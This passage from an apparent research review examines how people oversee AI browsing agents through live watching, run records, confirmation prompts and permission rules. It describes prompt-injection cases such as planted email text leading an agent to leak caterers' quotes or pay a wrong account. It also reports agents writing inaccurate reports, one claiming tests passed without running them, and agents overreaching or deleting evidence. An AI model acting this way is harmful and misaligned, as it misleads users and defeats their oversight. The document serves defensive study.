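In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to the experience of watching an AI browser. They studied dark patterns, which are deceptive interface designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. A site might tick a box for data sharing in advance, slip an extra item into the shopping cart, or imply that a purchase requires an account. The researchers built 16 mock shopping, social media and video websites, each with one such design.

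Deceptive design is related to prompt injection but different. The site's owner builds the trick into the interface, where it works on people as well as agents, and the agent can fall for it while still doing the user's task. A person supervising the agent is therefore more likely to notice a pre-ticked box than an injection's planted text, but may also accept the box out of habit.

Twenty-two people took part over Zoom. Each did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, an earlier OpenAI browsing agent. The researchers varied the order and did not tell participants that the study was about deceptive design. In the oversight condition, participants watched recordings of the agent at work, with its written plan in one panel and the web page in another. They could pause the video, signal approval by letting it continue, or signal disagreement by skipping the task. This setup resembled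 a watch mode, except that participants could not take over the page to correct individual steps.

When people oversaw the agent, their average avoidance rate across the 16 deceptive designs rose from about 72% to 84.5%. Tang and colleagues write that participants did better in 14 of the 16 tasks, but the rates they report show an improvement in ten, no change in four where everyone succeeded either way, and a decline in two.

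This comparison does not show how much the human overseer contributed, because the people working alone had no agent. In a separate test without an overseer, OpenAI's Operator avoided 11 of the designs. In the other five, it stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so the outcome depended much more on the person.

| Deceptive design | Avoided alone | Avoided while overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Bad defaults | 33.3% | 80.0% |
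| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Average of these five | 33% | 54% |
| Average of the other eleven | 90% | 98% |

For the 11 designs that the agent could handle by itself, an overseer could reach nearly 100% by letting the video play. The top five rows better indicate human judgement. People still did better there than on their own, but they let through nearly half of the deceptive designs. Each rate comes from about 11 people, so the fall for forced registration may come from the answers of one or two of them. Several participants considered it normal for websites to require an account, which is a reason to approve the step whether they or the agent carry it out.

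### Stopping without knowing why

Participants avoided more deceptive designs when overseeing the agent than when working alone, but apparently noticed fewer of them. They said they had been unaware of a deceptive design after 66% of the tasks they oversaw and 59% of those they did alone. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the results show no sign that overseeing made people more perceptive.

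Tang and colleagues attribute the higher avoidance to caution. People often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. They seem to have become more willing to object without getting better at telling deceptive pages from honest ones.

This kind of caution looks better in the experiment than it would in daily use. The researchers counted abandoning a task as one way to avoid a deceptive design, and every site contained such a design, so stopping was rarely a mistake. They included no honest websites, so they could not measure how often the same overseer would stop a harmless run.

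Watching the agent also narrowed what people looked at. Several participants examined only the product the agent had picked and ignored the alternatives. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," said one. Another accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then went back to the site later and decided they were probably too small. This suggests that people would struggle to catch slanted answers, because someone who looks only at the hotel the agent recommends can't discover that planted text kept a better one off the list.

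The two-panel display made supervision harder. Eight participants described switching back and forth between the plan and the page, often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, because the display showed its actions but not its reasons. One assumed that it had picked the cheapest product and asked the researchers whether that was correct. Such guessing would help a hijacked agent, because people who are used to supplying sensible reasons for an agent's behaviour can also supply them for actions it should not have taken.

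Participants also disliked losing control. They were happy to delegate form-filling and searching, but wanted to make financial decisions themselves and to choose when several options were reasonable. When the agent asked for approval, for instance before placing an order, they almost always examined the action before answering. Experiments on confirmation prompts can measure how well such answers separate dangerous actions from harmless ones.

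### Preventing a bad action or correcting it

If people supervising an agent miss so many problems, it may be more useful to change how often problems arise. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 participants in a live web environment. Most of the researchers had also worked on the deceptive-design study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

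One study compared four oversight strategies, which differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person stayed involved. The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how often people faced a problematic action than on whether they could correct one they could see. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but not with an equally strong increase in successful interventions once such an action was visible.

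The distinction matters because the harm that remains depends on both numbers. If problematic actions occur at rate *a* and people correct a share *c* of them, then

$$\text{uncorrected problematic actions} = a \times (1 - c)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes a problematic action in 40 of 100 runs and the user corrects 30% of them, leaving 28 uncorrected. If a plan halves the number of problematic actions, only 14 go uncorrected, even though the user still corrects 30%. Without the plan, the user would have to correct 65% to get the same result. Nothing in Li and colleagues' results suggests that a warning could raise the correction rate that much for an attack that is hard to check.

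Planning may also help against prompt injection, because if the agent draws up the plan before it opens any pages, the user can approve it before a stranger's text can influence the agent. The Comet agent's plan for summarizing a Reddit thread would not have included opening Gmail. If the software had held the agent to that plan, the attack would have failed. If it had only displayed the plan, the visit to Gmail would at least have departed from what the user had read. A plan gives much less protection against attacks that change a detail or slant an answer, because the agent can follow every step and still pay the wrong account or recommend the wrong hotel.

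However, Chen and colleagues did not set out to test this advantage, and they report on problematic actions in general without separating those that planted text might cause. An agent's plan will often show that it has misunderstood a request, but an injection met halfway through a run would not show in a plan made at the start. Plans may therefore prevent ordinary mistakes more effectively than hijackings.

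Interviews and other qualitative evidence helped to explain why people failed to intervene. They needed the right controls, but they also had to realise, while the agent was working, that a particular moment called for their judgement. Being more involved did not guarantee that they would realise this. No strategy was best on every subjective measure.

### The experiment that is still missing

More recent work has mostly dealt with an agent's own mistakes. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), 48 people monitored agents and repaired their errors. Checking at points along the way cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) is about locating an agent's errors, which a user can also do after the run.

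In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants completed six programming tasks with an agent while wearing eye-tracking glasses. Some tasks had an obvious defect, some had a silent one and some had none. The tasks without a defect let the researchers measure how often people object when nothing is wrong, which neither Li and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues could do. The researchers also distinguish between how careful people believe they have been, what they actually checked and whether they dealt with the defect. But the defects were in code, and no attacker had planted text for a browsing agent to read.

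An experiment on hijacking would need the same mixture of harmless and compromised runs, a live browsing agent, and a way for participants to stop it. It would also need to let participants do other things while the agent works. In the existing studies, their job for the session was to work with the agent or watch it, but someone who asks an AI browser for a summary has usually turned to another task before it finishes. The studies therefore measure how well people recognise problems when conditions for watching the agent are unusually good.

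These experiments support relying on the user's supervision only in fairly narrow circumstances. People who are watching tend to stop an agent when it does something unexpected, even if they can't say what is wrong, and that habit could catch an action unrelated to the task, such as the visit to Gmail. It offers little protection when the agent appears to be doing what the user asked. In the email and travel tasks, even with an alert that was always right, 85% of people reported nothing unusual, so for attacks of that kind developers have more to gain from preventing the action than from urging users to pay attention.

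## Experiments on checking an agent's record afterwards

A user who was busy while the agent worked can read its record later, at their own pace. But by then the agent has already acted, and the user still has to find the wrong step among the right ones.

### One wrong step among eight

In the invented record below, a user organising an event asks the agent to put three caterers' quotes from the inbox into a budget sheet and then send each caterer the event brief.

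| Step | Page | Action | Agent's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inbox | Open message from Alder Catering | Find the first quote |
| 2 | Budget sheet | Type 1,850 | Record Alder's quote |
| 3 | Inbox | Open message from Birch Kitchen | Find the second quote |
| 4 | Budget sheet | Type 2,100 | Record Birch's quote |
| 5 | Inbox | Open message from Cedar Foods | Find the third quote |
| 6 | Budget sheet | Type 1,990 | Record Cedar's quote |
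| 7 | Event brief | Paste three lines under "Notes" | Bring the brief up to date |
| 8 | Inbox | Send the brief to the three caterers | Send the brief as requested |

The agent's final answer reads: "I added the three quotes to your budget sheet and sent the event brief to all three caterers."

The mistake is in step 7, where the agent added three lines listing the quotes, so every caterer now knows what the others charge. The agent added them because of text in Cedar's message, below the part that the screenshot captured.

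A wrong step in an agent's record looks like the steps around it, and most records are long. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed browsing agents that could take up to 25 actions per task. Scrolling back and forth was among the most common patterns in 102 failed runs, so anyone auditing such a run has to check many scrolling steps. A record that keeps only screenshots also leaves out text that the model read, which is where an injection would be.

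The stated reasons don't help much either, because the agent under suspicion wrote them. "Bring the brief up to date" sounds routine. The harm comes from two steps combined. Pasting prices into a private document harms nobody by itself, and the user did ask the agent to send the brief, so someone who judged each row separately could approve all eight.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest whose organisers deliberately chose harmful actions related to the agent's task. In one scenario, an agent sorting email marks a message about a contract deadline as read. Dziemian and colleagues consider the logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, though they did not test this with readers.

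### Reading the answer is not an audit

Reading the final answer is much quicker than reading the record, but in the catering example the answer is entirely true and gives the user no reason to open the brief. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) found that a successful injection can leave no trace in the agent's final answer. An ordinary-looking answer is therefore weak evidence that nothing went wrong. The answer helps the user judge whether the agent did what they asked, but an audit also has to establish what else the agent did.

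An agent's final answer leaves out most of its actions even when nobody is attacking it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' closing reports with logs of their actions in 5,115 real sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

A useful summary has to be short, so some omissions are expected, but their pattern is more worrying. When an agent had kept to its stated plan, its report tended to match the log. The further it had strayed, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. If browsing agents report in the same way, they will tell users least about departures from the plan, which are what the victim of a hijacking most needs to know about.

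Nobody has shown that they do. The sessions all involved coding, the researchers weren't looking for injections, and four claims per report allow only a coarse comparison. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for only 36. In one unsupported case, the agent reported that all tests had passed without having run any. But they drew the sample from claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so reports as a whole are probably more accurate.

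### Three studies of how to display a run

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* to test whether people find more errors when the record is easier to read. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

In the opening study, participants used Magentic-UI, a research system whose browsing agent displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. They ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The participant and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

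In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and estimated one. Only three of the six participants noticed. The pizza failure is closer to an audit problem, because the agent's log listed three items as added when the cart contained two, and the participant believed the log.

Participants found the display wordy and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter ones. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. A "citation" display gave a paragraph justifying the answer, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed what a correct answer required, ticked off what the agent had done, and stated the agent's assumptions. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, then judged finished runs. The counts below are reconstructed from the published percentages.

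| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Each display was tested on different tasks, so some of the difference may be because some errors were easier to spot. Participants' explanations suggest another reason for the flowchart's poor result. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable", and a flowchart of the catering run would look reasonable too.

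The final study combined the specification with the full record, so clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four runs with this display and four with the usual one, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per run and could use the web. The counts here are also reconstructed from the published percentages and averages.

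| | Usual display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

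Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the redesign saved time without meaningfully improving accuracy. People missed exactly as many errors as before, and the two extra correct judgements came from people no longer rejecting right answers.

The redesign may do more harm by changing people's confidence than good by saving them time. With the usual display, people were noticeably less confident after accepting a wrong answer than after accepting a right one, and that doubt might have prompted them to check again. With the redesign, that difference disappeared. But the samples are tiny, so the time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence about missed errors is only just distinguishable from chance.

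The researchers wrote the new display's annotations by hand and followed the agent's account even where it was false, so the display showed a green tick when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. They suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

A checklist is also weak against prompt injection because it covers only what the user asked for, not anything else the agent did. A checklist for the catering run would have two items, quotes entered and brief sent, and both would be correctly ticked even though the agent had put the quotes in the brief. The list of assumptions is more promising, provided that whoever compiles it notices that the agent assumed the quotes belonged there.

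These were ordinary mistakes in answering questions, so the results don't give a detection rate for hijackings, but they give a rough idea of how long routine checking would take. Judging a run with the redesigned display took 221 seconds on average, and people caught 13 of 24 errors. If one run in 10,000 is hijacked, as assumed earlier, and hijackings are as easy to spot as these errors, people would have to spend about 1,100 hours checking runs for each hijacking they found, which no user will do.

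### Code that passed its checks

*Looks Fine to Me*, by Dissanayake and colleagues, examines more closely where checking fails. Each of the 36 participants had six programming tasks, two of which contained a silent defect, meaning that the agent's code was wrong but passed the software's basic checks. The instructions warned participants that passing these checks didn't guarantee correct code.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. The rate ranged from 1 in 12 for a function that merged class times to 9 in 12 for one that added up a member's bills. Average confidence varied little between tasks, from 3.8 to 4.5 out of 5. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

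They went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but examined a risk specific to the task in only 40. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant.

The billing task shows why general checking is not enough. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge revealed this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund did reveal it, because the balance should have been zero.

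Participants fixed 10 of 36 defects before the researchers showed them their results halfway through, and 18 of 35 afterwards. They checked about as often as before but recognised more of the defects they came across. An obvious failure also seemed to make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the contrast as suggestive. If alertness does fade this quickly, that is a bad sign for AI browsers, whose users may see hundreds of good runs between bad ones.

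The finding most likely to carry over to browsing is that people need to know what they are looking for. Asking "Does this run look all right?" is like rerunning the supplied example, whereas asking "Did anything leave my accounts that I didn't ask the agent to send?" is more like testing a refund, and would lead the reader of the catering record to open the brief. Confidence is probably as poor a guide in browsing as it was here, given the similar result with run displays.

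Other parts of the experiment have no counterpart in browsing. A programmer can rerun code with new inputs and fix it before anyone uses it, but a browsing run is hard to repeat because pages change and messages disappear, and the agent may already have sent something. The participants also had written requirements to test against, whereas a user's request may be one sentence long. They were checking a finished product, which is easier to test than a history of actions.

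Technical skill may only partly carry over to checking an agent's record. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, but those groups had only seven and six people respectively. In the experiment with compromised assistants, technical professionals had no visible advantage. Knowing the subject of the task may help more than knowing about computers. If so, an event organiser would be the best person to audit the catering run.

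### What a record must contain

People can learn a lot from a run record when it is complete and they have time to study it. For every step, Gan and colleagues stored the page address, a simplified version of the page's text, the action, its result, and screenshots from before and after. Their reviewers relied first on the actual state of the website, then on the screenshots, and last on the agent's own notes, which could never override the rest. They needed that rule because some agents had written that a task was nearly complete when a click had failed or a form remained unsaved.

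Across four sets of runs on the same 165 tasks, the reviewers found 47 successes that an automatic scorer had marked as failures. But they examined only runs marked as failures, so they already had a reason to look closely. The catering run would have been marked as a success, and nobody would have opened its record.

To check a record for an injection, a reader needs to know at least where each instruction came from, where each transmission went, and what the agent changed. The table shows what these details would add to the catering record.

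| Needed | In the record above | In a checkable record |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the instruction | "Bring the brief up to date" | The user's request, which doesn't mention this, and the full text of Cedar's message |
| Destination of the transmission | "The three caterers" | Three outside addresses and the exact document sent to them |
| State before and after | "Paste three lines" | The brief without prices, then with them |

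The destination and the state are easy to store, but the source is harder. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that a log can record that an agent retrieved some text without recording which passage influenced what it did next. The model reads the request and the page as one sequence, so the software can't simply look up which words it acted on. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording what entered the model's input rather than everything the agent could have consulted. This would preserve Cedar's message, but a person would still have to link it to what the agent did.

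The same proposal includes a way to check an agent's account of its actions, which may be unreliable. The agent writes its account, separate programs record its commands and file changes, and another process later compares the two. A browser could similarly log what it sends over the network, regardless of what the agent reports. The agent must also be unable to alter or delete the log, because a hijacked agent may try to remove the evidence, as the compromised email agent did.

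*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on developers to log inputs, actions, outcomes and the influence of retrieved information, and to let users inspect what an agent did for them. It asks organisations that deploy agents to protect the logs from tampering. *Auditable Agents* (2026) includes the approval state of each step in the record, which would help establish whether a user had allowed the step.

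A record this complete is a risk because it contains every message the agent opened. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends recording only what an audit needs and showing each reader only what their role requires. Users would see the consequential steps first, while developers could open the full sequence.

### Using the record once the harm is done

The stored state shows the user what to reverse. In the catering case, they can restore the old brief and, if the agent shared it by link, cut off access. If the agent sent the brief as an attachment, the user cannot get the prices back. A record of the earlier state is most useful for changes inside the user's own accounts, such as an altered setting or a deleted file, and least useful for data that has left them.

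It also identifies the people to notify. Alder and Birch have an interest in knowing that their competitors have seen their prices, but they cannot access the user's record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes a separate view for affected people that shows only the action that involved them, the reason given for it, the provider responsible and the remedy available.

An investigator can trace the prices in the brief back to step 7, and from there to Cedar's message. An operator that has stored what each agent read can then search for other runs that opened the same message or page, including runs whose users noticed nothing.

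Investigating suspicious runs also uses a reader's time far better than routine checking does. Suppose a complaint, an unfamiliar charge or an alert from an automated monitor narrows the search to a group of runs, one in ten of which is hijacked. At the same reading speed and detection rate as before, a reader would need a little over an hour to find each hijacking, instead of 1,100 hours.

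## Experiments on confirmation prompts and permission rules

Unlike a run record, which users see after the agent has acted, a confirmation prompt appears while they can still refuse the action. Whether the prompt protects them depends on how they use the pause before answering.

### Warnings that people stop seeing

People respond less to something the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues studied habituation to security warnings using functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning, and kept falling after that.

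Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people for longer in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). In their first experiment, they scanned participants and tracked their eyes over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined over the week, despite partly recovering overnight. In the second experiment, conducted outside the laboratory, people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their mobile devices over three weeks. They heeded the warnings much less by the end.

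In both experiments, the decline slowed when the researchers varied a warning's appearance with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom. According to BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), such changes helped users pay attention to warnings and heed them 20 percent more of the time.

Changing only the words in a prompt may not be enough to get people's attention. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which people saw a dialog many times in quick succession before its message changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. This matters for AI browsers because their confirmation prompts may show a different recipient or amount each time in an otherwise identical box.

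An agent's confirmation prompt is also probably easier to approve than a browser warning. A browser warning appears when an action may be dangerous, whereas a confirmation prompt comes from an agent people have chosen, in the middle of a task they want finished, and nearly always concerns a harmless step. This encourages approval fatigue, the tendency to allow requests without reading them after many harmless ones. The experiments on agents below can't measure how approval fatigue builds up over weeks, because each session lasted about an hour or less.

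### Approving everything, being asked sometimes and writing rules

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they tend either to prompt users often or to let a model review actions in a way that users can barely see or control. A third option is for users to write their own rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared all three approaches.

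The experiment took place in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven of these, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven were overreaching, meaning they went beyond the request. For example, the assistant bought travel insurance and read the user's private messages.

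The first group had to allow or deny every action. For the second group, a model decided beforehand which actions the assistant would ask about. The third group wrote four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | User's own rules |
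|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions let through, out of 7 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Share of prompts about overreaching actions that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People with their own rules blocked less overreach than people who approved every action, by about 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked about 14 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

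The rules offered little protection mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Their "ask" rules produced 199 prompts about overreaching actions, and they approved 133 of them. Only 15 overreaching actions went through automatically. For private information, "never" would have blocked both overreaching actions without stopping anything the user needed, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". That choice was understandable, because they didn't know what would come up during the day.

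The reason this group approved so many of the prompts is less clear. People who had chosen "never" saw no prompts for that category, which removed some of the requests they were most likely to refuse and raised the approval rate. But that can't account for the total let through, which includes everyone in the group. Recruitment doesn't explain it either. Just over half of the group joined in a later round that assigned everyone to the rules, but the gap from the approve-all group was larger, at 25 points, among people the software had assigned at random. Perhaps people felt that setting the rules had already covered some of the checking, though the experiment offers no way to test this.

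Participants also approved some kinds of action that they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, they had said how an assistant should handle examples of each kind of action. In the group with rules, 56 prompts concerned an overreaching action of a kind that the person had said the assistant should never take, and people approved 24 of them. This is consistent with people finding it easy to grant a request from a helper in mid-task, though a specific $12 insurance policy may also seem more reasonable than an unrequested purchase in the abstract.

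The prompts helped people block overreaching actions. People who were asked to approve every action refused about 60% of the overreaching ones and only 6% of the necessary ones. But they made their mistakes within 18 prompts, whereas Turan's capacity model assumes that a fresh reviewer makes none. Asking less often did not make people more careful. The AI model had flagged all seven overreaching actions and only three of the necessary ones, and people still approved 46% of the overreaching actions.

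Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that action, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, in the table's order. Other approvals are harder to defend. When people used their own rules, 17 of the 23 whom the assistant asked let it read their private messages.

These rates are only a rough guide to prompt injection. The assistant overreached without being prompted by planted text, and participants had no real money or messages at stake. More than a third of the actions were overreaching, a far higher share than a user would meet in practice. People might be more careful when the consequences are real, but they would probably miss more overreaching actions if those were rare.

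Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, including those in the group that blocked the least. An operator therefore can't judge a permission system by asking users whether they feel in control.

### Permissions with limits

The four categories may have been too broad for people to commit to a rule. "Never spend money" would have blocked the ride to the airport, and "always allow" would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a research system that offers narrower choices when the agent asks for permission. If the agent asks to email a report, the user can choose which files it may attach from then on and who may receive them.

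ConLeash describes each action by where its input comes from (*i*), where its output goes (*o*), how sensitive the data is (*s*) and what the action does, such as reading or deleting (*e*). An earlier permission, marked with a prime, covers a new action only if the action stays within it on all four:

$$i \sqsubseteq i' \quad\text{and}\quad o \sqsubseteq o' \quad\text{and}\quad s \sqsubseteq s' \quad\text{and}\quad e \sqsubseteq e'$$

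The symbol ⊑ means "no broader than". Permission to send brochures from the sales folder to one company would also cover sending another brochure to someone else at that company. Sending a file from a different folder, or to an address outside the company, would trigger a new prompt.

Sixteen people each completed three tasks with ConLeash and three with an ordinary dialog offering "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". The tasks came from a pool of six, four of which included actions the user had not requested. In one of these four, the agent sent a project update to the right company and then emailed confidential revenue data to two outsiders.

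With ConLeash, 46.3% of people's decisions were lasting permissions with limits. With the ordinary dialog, 13.3% were lasting permissions, and none of those had limits. Earlier permissions covered 41.9% of the agent's actions under ConLeash, which reduced the number of prompts. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

This contrasts with Yan's participants, who mostly refused to decide anything in advance. The ConLeash participants had a real file and recipient in front of them when they decided, and they could grant a narrow permission. That seems to make it easier to commit, although the two groups also differed. The researchers recruited the ConLeash participants through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, and more than half of them used AI agents at least daily.

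Participants could also write ConLeash rules in their own words, such as one forbidding the agent to send a certain tax document. The system enforced 45 of their 48 rules correctly and failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". But the task instructions had told participants what needed protecting, whereas someone setting up an AI browser has to guess. To stop the Comet attack, for example, a user would have to think of writing a rule about Reddit replies.

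The limits matter because a plain "Always Allow" covers so much. The researchers replayed 50 recorded sessions in which developers' agents took 291 actions that went beyond what the user had approved. A plain "Always Allow" would not have prompted the user again for any of them. ConLeash caught 278, but the user would still have to refuse each one. If users refused 60% of these prompts, as Yan's approve-all group did with overreach, they would have stopped about 57% of the 291 actions.

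Even that may be too optimistic. Before the experiment, only three of the 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" to make prompts go away, yet during the experiment they rarely chose it in the ordinary dialog. They may have been more careful than they are at home because a researcher was moderating each session by video call.

### Letting a model answer for the user

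If a model could predict the user's answers, it could handle the easy requests and leave the user fewer to consider. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this for decisions about personal data. The researchers asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant. For each of 20 requests, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool, such as a passport number with a travel service. They could say yes or no, and either make the answer permanent or have the assistant ask again next time.

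Participants tended to share too much data. Five of the requests included data that the task did not need, and every question carried a warning that this might happen. Nobody gave the appropriate answer for every item. Participants shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they had correctly judged it unnecessary.

The researchers' predictor combined a language model, which saw the person's earlier decisions, with a method that looked for people who had decided similarly.

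| What the predictor had to work with | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No earlier decisions by the user | 66.9% |
| Decisions on 1 to 4 earlier requests | 77.7% |
| All available earlier decisions | 85.1% |
| The same, but only the most confident 25.9% of predictions | 94.4% |

These figures look less impressive when compared with a program that always answers "yes". People allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 test decisions, so that program would have been right 69.3% of the time. This is slightly better than the predictor did without any history, though the program would also have allowed all the sharing that users refused. With the full history, the predictor still allowed 15.2% of that refused sharing.

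The test was also easier than real use, because Wu and colleagues included only permanent answers. People gave those less than half the time, and the requests they wanted to consider again are probably the hard ones. If the predictor answered only when it was most confident, the user would still have to answer about three quarters of the requests.

A more basic problem is that an accurate predictor reproduces the user's mistakes. Someone who habitually shares data that a task doesn't need will train the predictor to do the same, so it would give them little protection against a hijacked agent that asked for more than the task required. It might still save a careful user some effort.

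### Where people want to be asked

Some actions bother people much more than others. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

The average rating was 4.65 for drafting and sending an email to a professor, and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks. The lowest rating was for checking whether an assignment was ready to submit, although the researchers had designed that task to have the highest stakes. In that task the agent only identified the right file, which the student could check before doing anything, whereas an email reaches someone else and can't be recalled.

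All 20 students objected to OpenClaw sending the email without showing it to them first, though most thought the message was adequate. One student who had told the agent to send it still expected a chance to review the final text. When asked what safeguards they wanted, 15 chose better previews before actions and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts.

The high rating may partly be a reaction to that surprise. Only one of the five tasks involved contacting anybody, and all the students were at one university. But the difference is large, and it suggests that it is reasonable for a browser to ask for confirmation before contacting anyone. That is often the last moment when a user can stop a leak, as it was in the Comet attack.

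This preference is less useful against hidden transfers of private data, which don't look like messages. To follow the students' preference, a developer would have to make the browser ask the user whenever private data was about to leave, not only when the agent pressed "Send". A preference survey can't show whether products actually ask at such moments.

### Two prompts for one payment

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a joiner's invoice, but planted text in an email has led the agent to enter the wrong bank account. The browser might show either of these two prompts before the payment.

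| Information | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Make a payment | Make a payment |
| Payee | Not shown | Harlow Joinery, account ending 4471 |
| Amount | Not shown | £1,240 |
| Source of the instruction | Not shown | You asked to pay the invoice. The account number comes from an email received today. |

The first prompt would look the same if the account were correct, so even an attentive user couldn't use it to tell the two payments apart. Showing the payee and amount lets the user make a sensible refusal. The students' requests for previews support showing these details, as does the ConLeash test. People using ConLeash gave a median rating of 5 out of 5 for understanding what they were authorizing, compared with 4 for the ordinary dialog. However, ConLeash also changed the available choices, so the test can't isolate the effect of the details.

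Yan's experiment suggests that detailed prompts are only a partial defence. Every prompt showed the relevant data, recipient or amount, but people asked to approve every action still allowed 40% of the overreach. About a third of them bought the $25 lounge pass even though the prompt showed its price. No group saw prompts without these details, so the experiment can't show how much the details helped. An account number is also harder to judge than a lounge pass, so the browser could help by showing the account that the user paid last time.

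None of these studies tested a prompt that showed the source of an instruction. The best support for such a prompt is indirect. Participants in Wu and colleagues' study shared unneeded data about half as often when they recognised that the task didn't need it. Telling the user that the account number came from today's email might lead to a similar judgement. The browser could search for the number in the pages and messages the agent had read and show where it appeared. It should also take the payee and amount from the payment form, not from the agent's description.

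The research on habituation also supports making the prompt look different when the payee is new. Vance and colleagues varied the appearance of warnings regardless of risk, so they did not test a design that shows a red background only for new payees. Such a design would at least avoid relying on users to spot four changed digits in a familiar box.

The prompt could also offer a limited permission, such as allowing future payments to this account up to a certain amount. If the user had already granted such a permission for the joiner's usual account, ordinary invoices would go through without a prompt, and the new account number would trigger one. But a user who then granted it for the new account would authorize later payments to the attacker too, so a first payment to a new account should probably need approval for that payment only.

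## Tests of when agents ask and when automated monitors raise an alarm

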